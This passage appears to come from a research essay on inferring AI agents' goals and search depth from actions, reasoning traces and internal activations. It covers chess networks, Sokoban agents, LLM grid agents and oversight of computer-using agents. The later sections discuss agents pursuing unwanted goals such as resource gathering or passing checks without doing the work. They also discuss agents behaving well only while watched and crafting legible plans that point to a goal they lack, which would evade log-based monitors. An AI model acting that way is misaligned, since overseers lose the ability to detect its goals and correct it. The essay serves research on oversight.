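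An agent can thus write out a deep search and still choose as a shallow planner would, so an observer shouldn't assume that the choice used the whole search. Suppose that in its trace an agent first values the position right after move A at 3 and the one after move B at 1, then finds a reply that lowers A to −1 and leaves B at 1. The agent plays A. With β = 1, an observer who assumes that the agent used its whole tree gives this move a probability of 0.12 if the agent wants to win and 0.88 if it wants to lose. Starting from even odds, this observer infers with probability 0.88 that the agent is trying to lose, while an observer who assumes a myopic choice based on the first values infers with the same probability that it is trying to win.

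Chen and colleagues tested one game, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. Stronger models may make more use of the reasoning they write out. An observer would have to measure how much each model does so, but for most closed models only the developer has the complete traces.

### Whether the trace contains the decision

Reasoning traces may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys evidence that language models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and that some keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Traces tend to be more reliable when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers test traces before using them as evidence, by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely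 does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied this kind of test to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a nine-by-nine grid in text form and had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it name a move at once. The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through. When the model announced a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

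About half of a typical trace therefore comes after the decision, and an observer who read that half as search would overestimate how much planning went into the move. The text before the decision does affect the move. Given the prompt from one decision and the reasoning from another, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.60 to the move that matched the reasoning and at most 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. A sentence that contains no search can also determine the move. When the model's confidence in its preferred move was below 70 per cent, adding a sentence saying that its second choice was correct always made it switch. When its confidence was 95 per cent or more, it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time.

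### Look-ahead inside chess networks

Networks can also look ahead without writing anything down. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela that proposes moves, without the search program that normally surrounds it. This network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares involved. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not.

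The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original one. If the correct move became less probable, those activations carried information the network needed. The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

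Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the player's second move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

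Researchers can use interventions like these to establish a minimum search depth, which they can't do from moves alone. If disturbing the network's information about a move two half-moves after the current one changes the move it chooses, this is good evidence that it looked at least that far ahead. The result doesn't show how deep the network usually searches, because the researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

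The network also does not always play the winning move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to the activations at each earlier layer, which shows the move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the final layer picked another. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, since a probe could predict the player's second move in the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The later layers gave more weight to safety, and when the researchers changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent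 of the puzzles it had got wrong.

This is the reverse of the knight sacrifice, because the network finds the sacrifice but doesn't play it. An observer who sees only the quiet move might conclude that the network didn't search far enough, or that it values safety more than winning. The activations rule out the first explanation, but the observer still has to decide whether the caution is part of the goal or a flaw in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour can't settle this, but two other pieces of evidence suggest a flaw in the planner. The network's second output, which estimates the result of the game, rated the winning move above the chosen one in 97 per cent of these puzzles. The search that supplies the network's training targets also put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the winning move.

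Reading an evaluation function from inside an agent has limits. Leela's estimate of the result is the kind of score an observer would want, but the network's choice of move doesn't always follow it. The probabilities it gives to the moves it rejects can be more useful. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network ranked the solution second in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed. An observer who recorded only its chosen move would not know that it had ranked the solution so highly.

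Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined that newer network in more detail. (Miłosz and colleagues consider "grandmaster-level" too strong, because such ratings come from online blitz and games between engines.) Lin and colleagues approximated each layer with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at once. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "squares that an enemy rook defends along its row". They traced the pathway to each candidate move by switching features off one at a time and measuring the effects on later features and on the move.

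In one position, White can give checkmate at once with a queen capture. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen capture's probability to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the feature that detects it on g2 raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. The researchers traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. An observer who explained this mistake by fitting a search depth would have misread it, because seeing the checkmate takes a search of only one half-move and the fault was in how the network weighed the position.

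Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's two leading moves across many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, 7 per cent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both, falling to 1.6 per cent when the network clearly favoured one move. The network seems to work out its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately, so it could look further ahead for one move than for another. Assuming a single search depth would then be too simple even within one position. These results come from one network, and the feature labels are approximate. Some of the features for complex tactics matched their descriptions only about 70 per cent of the time.

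### Reading a plan before the agent carries it out

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one careless push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan.

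The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to mark the long route as planned. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits based on untrained probes worked at most about a third of the time on average. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, the plans in its activations became more accurate, as one would expect if it used the extra time to search.

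Its search appears to work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism in a similar network. Particular channels in the network's memory store future moves, and learned connections extend these paths square by square. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form. Such a search has no single depth, but it marks the places it is working back from, which would be worth looking for in an agent whose goal is unknown.

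A decoded plan lets the observer use moves the agent hasn't made yet as evidence. In the gem maze, an observer who assumed the right search depth couldn't tell the gem-seeker from the key collector until the agent walked to the door. Suppose a probe predicts that walk correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the probe indicates the door when the agent has just picked up the key, the probability that the agent wants the gem rises from 0.47 to 0.78. Seeing the walk would raise it to 0.87. If the door is in the plan before the agent sets out for the key, the agent can't be the shallow gem-seeker who hasn't discovered the lock.

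A probe that predicts well may still be reading information that the agent doesn't use. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes were accurate, but that only the one for box directions strongly affected the agent's moves. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one.

Language models also plan without writing out their reasoning, though apparently not very far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found features in Qwen-3 models that represent a word the model is about to use, such as "accountant", and cause it to write "an" first. This ability grew with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested models on path-finding problems without written reasoning and found that GPT-5.4 could plan at most seven steps,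 and smaller models four or five after extra training.

### When the agent is wrong about its surroundings

The gem maze and the chess examples assume that the agent knows the position it is in. Language model agents can be wrong about this, which is another possible explanation for odd behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B in grids 7 to 15 squares wide, with a goal square and varying numbers of walls. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of an agent trying to reach the goal.

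The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An observer using inverse planning might conclude that the agent wants the key for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that training led the model to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the agent's moves would find it hard to tell a weak desire for keys from a habit of treating them as useful.

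To find out how the agent perceived the grid, they trained probes to reconstruct it from the agent's activations just before it began to reason. The reconstructed maps identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then judged each move by the reconstructed map instead of the real grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. An observer who assumed that the agent saw the grid accurately would have counted those moves as evidence against the goal it actually had.

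This figure probably overstates the role of false beliefs. It was highest in the more open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good and many moves will look optimal on a mistaken map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall than the decoded one, which suggests that the probes missed some of the information the agent used.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Their best probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. The best result for the next five moves in order was only 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent, although a probe could beat that just by learning that agents tend to keep walking in the same direction. An observer who wants the agent's longer plan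 may need to use activations from before it reasons, but probes have so far recovered little of the plan from them.

Okcu and colleagues combined beliefs and values in one measurement. From 3,194 decisions in their key-and-door grid, they used probes to estimate where the agent took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then fitted a value g to each state so that a noisily rational agent, looking one step ahead, would make the moves the model made. Their belief–action gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its estimated beliefs:

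R = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(s_a)]

Here s_a is the state that follows the chosen action a, b runs over all available actions, and E is an average over the states the agent might believe it is in. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Over the same period, the agent's position became harder to read from its activations, as the probe's accuracy on new states fell from 35 to 13 per cent. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the action into line with the agent's values without giving the agent a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked the way, but the model then moved into the wall.

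An observer can learn little about what the agent wants from a move like that, because the failure lies between its beliefs and its action. But the measured gap depends on the accuracy of the fitted values, which predicted 45 per cent of moves in new states after reasoning and 29 per cent before, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Some of the gap must therefore come from errors in g. Also, g is not the agent's goal, since a square next to the key can score highly just because the key opens the door.

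### Using internal evidence in the inference

The simplest use of a measurement is to adjust the prior on depth. Let m be the result of a test on the agent's trace or activations, d its planning depth and g now a candidate goal. If the result depends only on the depth, Bayes' rule gives

P(g, d | actions, m) ∝ P(actions | g, d) · P(m | d) · P(d) · P(g)

The observer of the gem maze, who considered deep and shallow search equally likely, could also use a test that returns "deep" for 90 per cent of deep planners and 10 per cent of shallow ones. If the test returns "deep" for this agent, the probability that the gem is its goal rises from 0.32 to 0.44 after two moves, and from 0.78 to 0.86 after three. The test helps most early on, before the agent's moves have revealed its depth.

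P(m | d) is the difficult term because d has to be the depth that governs the agent's choice. If agents that choose myopically write deep search trees as often as other agents do, seeing a deep tree should not change the observer's beliefs about d. An observer could fit Chen and colleagues' w on tasks with known goals, much as Shah and colleagues learned their planner models. This carries the same risk that the agent plans differently when nobody has set its goal.

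The agent's architecture is a poor substitute, because the number of layers rules out almost no search depths. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs networks of k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph. For a network with 15 layers, like the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, that would be 4,097 steps, far more than the seven moves that Cruz found. The construction doesn't set an upper limit, so other 15-layer networks might look even further ahead.

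Internal evidence can also test the planner model directly. If the agent is a gem-seeker, it fetches the key because the door is locked. If the observer could make it believe that the door was open, it should walk past the alcove, whereas a key collector should still fetch the key. Bush and colleagues' edits suggest that such tests are feasible in small game-playing networks, but edits to language models' activations have been much less reliable. Okcu and colleagues pushed GPT-OSS-20B's activations towards a chosen action and got that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random push. Editing the written reasoning works far better, but a language model that acts on an unsupported sentence may just be following a suggestion, so its response wouldn't show why it had planned to fetch the key.

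The chess methods are also circular when used to infer goals. Jenner and colleagues knew which future move to look for because each puzzle came with its solution, and they left out puzzles that the network failed because they wouldn't have known which line it was considering. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has no such solution, and would have to find the best line for each candidate goal, searching about as far as the agent does, and then check which line appears in the activations. Probes like those used in Sokoban avoid this because they are trained on the agent's own later moves, but they need many examples of its behaviour and a good guess about how it stores its plans.

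## What goal inference could do for the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent that works on a computer can leave a complete log of the commands it ran and the files it changed. An overseer could apply goal inference to this log to estimate the probability that the agent is pursuing something other than its assigned task. The overseer would list the agent's possible goals, choose a family of planner models, compute the goal posterior from the logged actions, and send the most suspicious runs to a human reviewer. These steps are all feasible in small puzzles, but some of what they require is missing for open-ended computer tasks.

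### From a log to a flag

The overseer would start the list of goals with the assigned task, then add unwanted goals, such as collecting money or computing power for its own sake, or passing the automatic checks without doing the work. The gem maze has three objects and so three obvious candidates, but the list for a computer task has no natural end. A language model could propose more candidates, much as a vision-language model did for Zandonati and colleagues' robot.

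The planner models need a value for every action under every goal. In a maze, the observer can compute these values by searching. On a computer, an action can be any command or message, and its effects may depend on other people, so an exact search is infeasible. A language model could replace the search. The overseer would instruct the model to pursue each candidate goal and measure how likely it would be to take the logged actions. This works only if a model told to pursue a goal acts like an agent that really has it.

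The tasks are also long. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, give time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time is robust, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours.

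An agent can complete a 27-hour task by choosing one sensible step after another, without planning 27 hours ahead, so overseers can't use its time horizon to decide what search depth to assume. They also can't infer an agent's goal from the fact that it passed a check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators score their work holistically rather than by algorithm, so overseers should expect many runs that pass the automatic check but produce inadequate work. Such a run could come from an agent of limited ability or from one whose goal was to pass the check.

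Programs that infer goals from lists of actions already exist. In goal recognition, a branch of planning research, the observer gets a formal description of the domain, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an established method in four such domains, with about 14 candidate goals per problem. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, including ties for first.

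| Method | A tenth of the actions | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead on sparse evidence is misleading, because it named almost five goals on average, while the established method named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests it was guessing from its general knowledge of the domain. The plans were also short by the standards of computer work. They averaged 52 actions in the domain with the longest plans, and GPT-5.4 was right in only 54 per cent of the problems there, even when it saw every action.

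The established method counts landmarks, which are actions that any agent must take to reach a goal. It ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that have appeared. This is attractive for deep planners because it requires no assumption about search depth. An agent that wants the gem has to take the key however far ahead it looks. But the method would confuse an instrumental step with a final goal. Suppose the gem has three landmarks (taking the key, opening the door and taking the gem) and the key has only one. When the agent takes the key, the key scores 1 and the gem scores a third. The gem's score reaches 1 only when the agent picks it up. The method therefore suits lists in which no goal is a step towards another. It would not suit an overseer's list that includes gathering resources, which can be a step towards other goals on the list.

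### How much a flag is worth

Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 has an unwanted goal, and an agent's log is 50 times as probable under that goal as under the assigned task. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior probability is

50 / (50 + 999) = 4.8%

A reviewer who opens such a log will find an innocent agent about 20 times in 21.

The same calculation for 100,000 agents shows why the flag may still be worth having. One hundred of them have the unwanted goal. If the overseer flags 90 per cent of these and 1.8 per cent of the others, it makes 90 correct flags and about 1,800 false ones. Reviewers then read less than 2 per cent of the logs, including those of 90 of the 100 agents they are looking for. This is useful if each review takes little effort, but shutting down every flagged agent automatically would stop 20 agents without the unwanted goal for each one that has it.

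If 1 agent in 1,000 has the unwanted goal, the evidence would have to favour that goal by about 1,000 to 1 to make it as likely as not. Two independent pieces of evidence, each favouring it by 50 to 1, would raise the probability to 71 per cent. But two actions scored with the same wrong planner model are not independent, because whatever made the first look suspicious will probably affect the second. The overseer also has to guess the prior probability of the unwanted goal. If only 1 agent in 100,000 has it, one piece of evidence favouring it by 50 to 1 leaves the probability at 0.05 per cent.

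### When preparation looks like a goal

Goal inference can produce many false alarms if it assumes that the agent searches less deeply than it does. For example, an agent with a big data set to analyse might first obtain more disk space, copy the data to a faster server, extend its session and reserve extra processors. All four steps will be useful later in the task, but a planner model that stops searching before then misses that benefit. Under that model, each step is a mistake for an agent that wants to do the analysis but is expected of an agent that wants to collect resources, so the inference can wrongly favour the second goal.

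With the same numbers as in the gem maze, each step has probability 0.12 under the assigned task and 0.88 under the unwanted goal. Four steps multiply the odds of the unwanted goal by almost 3,000, raising its probability from 0.1 to 75 per cent. An observer with the right search depth gives each step a probability of 0.88 under both goals, so its estimate stays at 0.1 per cent.

Every agent with a task like this will prepare in much the same way, so the errors don't average out. If a tenth of the 99,900 innocent agents have such tasks, the overseer flags those 9,990 agents, each with a stated probability of 75 per cent. Even if it also flags all 100 agents with the unwanted goal, only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

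Keeping the search depth uncertain limits how strongly the steps can count against the agent. Suppose the overseer considers deep and shallow search equally likely. The probability of the four steps under the assigned task is then half what it would be for a deep planner, plus a tiny contribution from the shallow one, so the evidence against the agent can't exceed 2 to 1. If the overseer gives deep search a probability of only 10 per cent, the limit is 10 to 1, and the probability of the unwanted goal reaches 1 per cent. In general, the limit is one divided by the prior probability of deep search, provided the steps are as likely for a deep planner pursuing the assigned task as they are under the unwanted goal. Jacob and colleagues' maze experiment tested inference with an unknown depth, though their observer knew the form of the agents' evaluation function.

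This protection also applies to an agent that really does collect resources for their own sake. Such an agent would take the same four steps, and the overseer would give its true goal a probability of only 0.2 per cent. To distinguish it from an agent that needs the resources for something else, the overseer has to look at what the agent does once it has enough.

### Reconstructing what language models value

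Some researchers have applied related methods to language models, mostly to recover goals they had trained into the models themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) produce less toxic text. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from before the training.

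The inferred rewards correctly classified 84 per cent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. They did slightly better than the reward model used in training, so they can't have been exact copies of it. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

The experiment also shows the identifiability problem. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the inferred reward for the smaller model. Eight performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence. To check the inferred rewards, the researchers also trained new models on them. In the smaller model, the original training had cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, and training on the inferred reward cut it to 6.2. For the larger model,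 the corresponding figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The close match in the larger model is weak evidence for the inferred reward, since the original training had barely changed that model.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. They describe each output o by a list of features φ(o) and give it the reward θ·φ(o), where θ is a list of weights. For the same prompt, they compare an output o⁺ from the trained model with an output o⁻ from the model before training:

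P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

The constant α plays the role of β. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over θ, which narrows as more pairs arrive. On toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's output higher in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

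The uncertainty in the reward was more useful than the reward itself for detecting unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the resulting outputs. When they ranked outputs by this uncertainty, an output from an altered prompt ranked above one from an unaltered prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for an ordinary toxicity score. An overseer could use this uncertainty to decide when not to trust an inferred goal.

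A narrow posterior can still be wrong. Splitting the inference into five rounds made the posterior much narrower than a single round did but did not improve accuracy, which was 75.2 per cent with five rounds and 76.0 with one. The reward from the first round also had a loophole that let a model trained on it avoid toxic words by breaking off into fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on the later rewards wrote normally.

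Both methods need examples from before and after training, so they recover what the training changed. In both cases, the researchers chose which property to look for. Bou and colleagues also treat a whole output as a single choice. This is reasonable for continuations of about 20 tokens, but it cannot represent planning depth, and an agent's log may contain thousands of choices that depend on one another.

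Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, do use a model of how the agent reasons. They gave language models situations in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. The model had to choose what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed a noisily rational speaker who values a remark by

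U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, and U_soc measures how good it is likely to make the listener feel. U_pre measures how well the remark projects the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. The observer infers the weights ω.

Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with different amounts of reasoning. On held-out answers the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. Giving the models instructions was a better check, because their goal was then known. Telling them to be informative raised the weight on information, as expected. Telling them to make someone feel good mainly raised the weight on presentation and lowered the weight on information, so an observer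 who looked only at the social weight could have missed the goal.

The instructions also changed the language models' behaviour more than they change people's, so an instructed model may exaggerate the goal it has been given if an overseer uses it as the planner model. The method is also limited because its three values come from research on people, it assumes a fixed depth of social reasoning, and it needs a short menu of phrases. Murthy and colleagues ran into technical problems at several points when they tried to extend it to freely written answers.

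### Whether there is one goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can objectively measure what an agent is directed towards. They criticise, among other things, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that treats a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that optimising for that goal predicts its behaviour. This measure is close to the likelihood in inverse planning, so the criticism also applies to inverse planning.

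A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything to eat, and its path fits all of these goals. If a goal is a list of conditions, adding one that would have held anyway gives a different goal that fits the path equally well. The mouse also doesn't have to represent the goal fully, since it may have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Ability is also hard to judge from the path, because if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse seeking cheese, and wandering at random counts as optimal.

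An overseer can partly answer the first point by adding up the probabilities of goals that call for the same response. For example, it rarely matters whether an agent wants to finish a report or to finish it neatly. But it does matter whether an agent wants to collect only the resources its task needs or somewhat more. These two goals predict the same actions until the agent has enough for the task.

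To account for an agent's ability, Everitt and colleagues first measure what it can do in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this remedy and accept that it could in theory deal with such cases. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give reward in only a few states. This approach, which they tested in toy environments, doesn't require naming a goal. It might pick out systems that deserve a closer look, but the overseer would still have to work out their goals.

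Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a good reason for caution about raw weights, since many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, but the probes that recovered plans from Sokoban players used activations.

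The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. They propose watching agents in realistic simulations without first deciding what the agents want, but concede that people may later use agents in ways that no present simulation covers.

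### Agents that foresee how they will be read

Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the maze. If the first mouse sees the second turn away from the cheese, the second may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects it to think, and the computation grows rapidly with each further layer of this reasoning. An overseer faces the same difficulty with an agent that knows someone will read its log. An agent that searches deeper than its observer may be able to include the observer's conclusions among the consequences it plans for.

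The hardest objection to using goal inference for oversight is that an agent with an unwanted goal might do exactly what the assigned task requires whenever someone is watching. Its log would then be equally probable under the assigned goal and the unwanted one, so the probability of the unwanted goal would stay at 0.1 per cent, however long the log is and however deeply the planner model searches. The agent would do the assigned work for as long as this continued, but overseers couldn't tell from the log what it would do later.

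Research on legible planning studies the cooperative version of this situation, in which an agent chooses actions that make its goal plain. Dragan and colleagues developed the idea for robot arms, which would exaggerate a reaching movement so that a person could tell early on which object they were reaching for. In a user study, people preferred these movements to the most efficient ones. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend the idea to general planning problems. Their model observer scores each goal g by comparing the best possible plan with the best plan that includes the steps seen so far:

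R(g) = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan containing the observed steps

The observer then gives each goal a probability proportional to exp(R(g)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to waste. The agent searches for a plan that makes this distribution as close as possible to certainty about its true goal.

For example, suppose two goals are each 10 steps away and the routes share their first five steps. After three steps on the shared road, R is 1 for both goals and the observer can't separate them. Another road leads only to the first goal and takes 12 steps. After three steps on it, the shortest possible total is 12 steps for the first goal and 16 for the second, because the agent would have to turn back to reach the second. With τ = 0.1, the observer gives the first goal a probability of 0.89. The agent takes two extra steps to make its goal clear early. Persiani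 and Hellström found that legibility generally reduces efficiency, and that the planner needs a term to balance the two.

Whether a plan is legible depends on the observer, so the agent has to work with the observer's model of the agent, which may be wrong. In the gem maze, a deep planner could walk to the door first, find it locked where the observer can see, and then fetch the key. An observer who assumes shallow search would understand this route, assigning a probability of 0.79 that the gem was the goal after the first move and 0.87 after the agent took the key. On the efficient route, the same observer assigned the gem only 0.06 when the agent took the key.

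Legible planning could help overseers mainly by making ordinary agents look less suspicious. If it cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 1.8 to 0.18 per cent and the overseer still flagged 90 per cent of the agents with the unwanted goal, a third of all flags would be correct instead of one in 21. The 90 per cent is the weaker assumption, because a legible plan points clearly to one goal on the observer's list but doesn't prove the agent has it. An agent that can predict the observer's conclusions could make its plan point just as clearly to a goal it doesn't have.

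### Working around a plan the observer can't follow

The overseer could use a strong AI planner as the planner model, ideally a copy of the agent. That would match the agent's search depth and much of its evaluation function, but the copy would have to be run once for every candidate goal. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tested a small version of this idea. They trained one agent to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid, then used its networks as the starting point for modelling another agent, which was heading for an edge of the grid. The system received no labelled actions or rewards, and a decoy moved around the grid at random. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the second agent performed almost as well as the agent itself. But the two agents had similar architectures, and Kuhn and colleagues did not test how performance falls as the agents become less alike.

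A strong planner may also be a poor judge of what a plan is for, which can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes models as weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. GPT-5.4's results in goal recognition are further evidence, since it did worse than a much smaller open model. A copy of the agent would also share any unwanted goal the agent has, and so might not faithfully simulate other goals.

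An overseer who can't understand an agent's individual moves can infer its goal from outcomes. For example, someone who can't follow a chess engine's moves may still know roughly how often an engine with each possible goal would win. Suppose an engine whose goal is to win would beat a certain opponent in 90 per cent of games, and one whose goal is to capture material would do so in 70 per cent. If the engine wins 18 games out of 20, the odds shift by a factor of about 10 towards winning as its goal. Deeper search makes this inference easier, because a more capable agent achieves its goal more reliably. The experiment in which a robot inferred Alice's preferences from the state of her room tested a related idea in simulation.

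The overseer sees an outcome only after the agent has acted, though, and that outcome may be the harm the overseer wanted to prevent. A contained test environment is therefore a better place to collect outcomes. The overseer also needs to know what an agent could achieve with each candidate goal, and to choose tests in which those goals lead to different results.

The overseer can also vary the environment. In the data-analysis example, it could give the agent all the disk space and processors it could need before it starts. Neither a shallow nor a deep planner would then have a reason to gather more, so the observer's assumption about depth would hardly matter. If the probabilities are the same as before, each new test in which the agent still gathers more multiplies the odds of the unwanted goal by 7.4. Four such results would again raise that goal's probability to 75 per cent, but this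 time the evidence would justify the increase.

Arghal and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B. They removed the door that made a key useful, and they also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. In these two-route grids, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key. Varying the task revealed an attraction to keys that the original version had hidden.

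Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal completely if the observer designs the environments. Arghal and colleagues point out that the proof requires an agent that sees everything, always maximises the same reward and carries its behaviour over perfectly to new environments. They consider language models unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that recognises a test and behaves differently in it breaks the last condition. Testing with outcomes has the same weakness, and treating the agent's search depth as uncertain doesn't help, because the problem isn't how far the agent searches. The overseer could add the agent's expectations about being watched to the planner model, but would then have to simulate an agent that is simulating the overseer.
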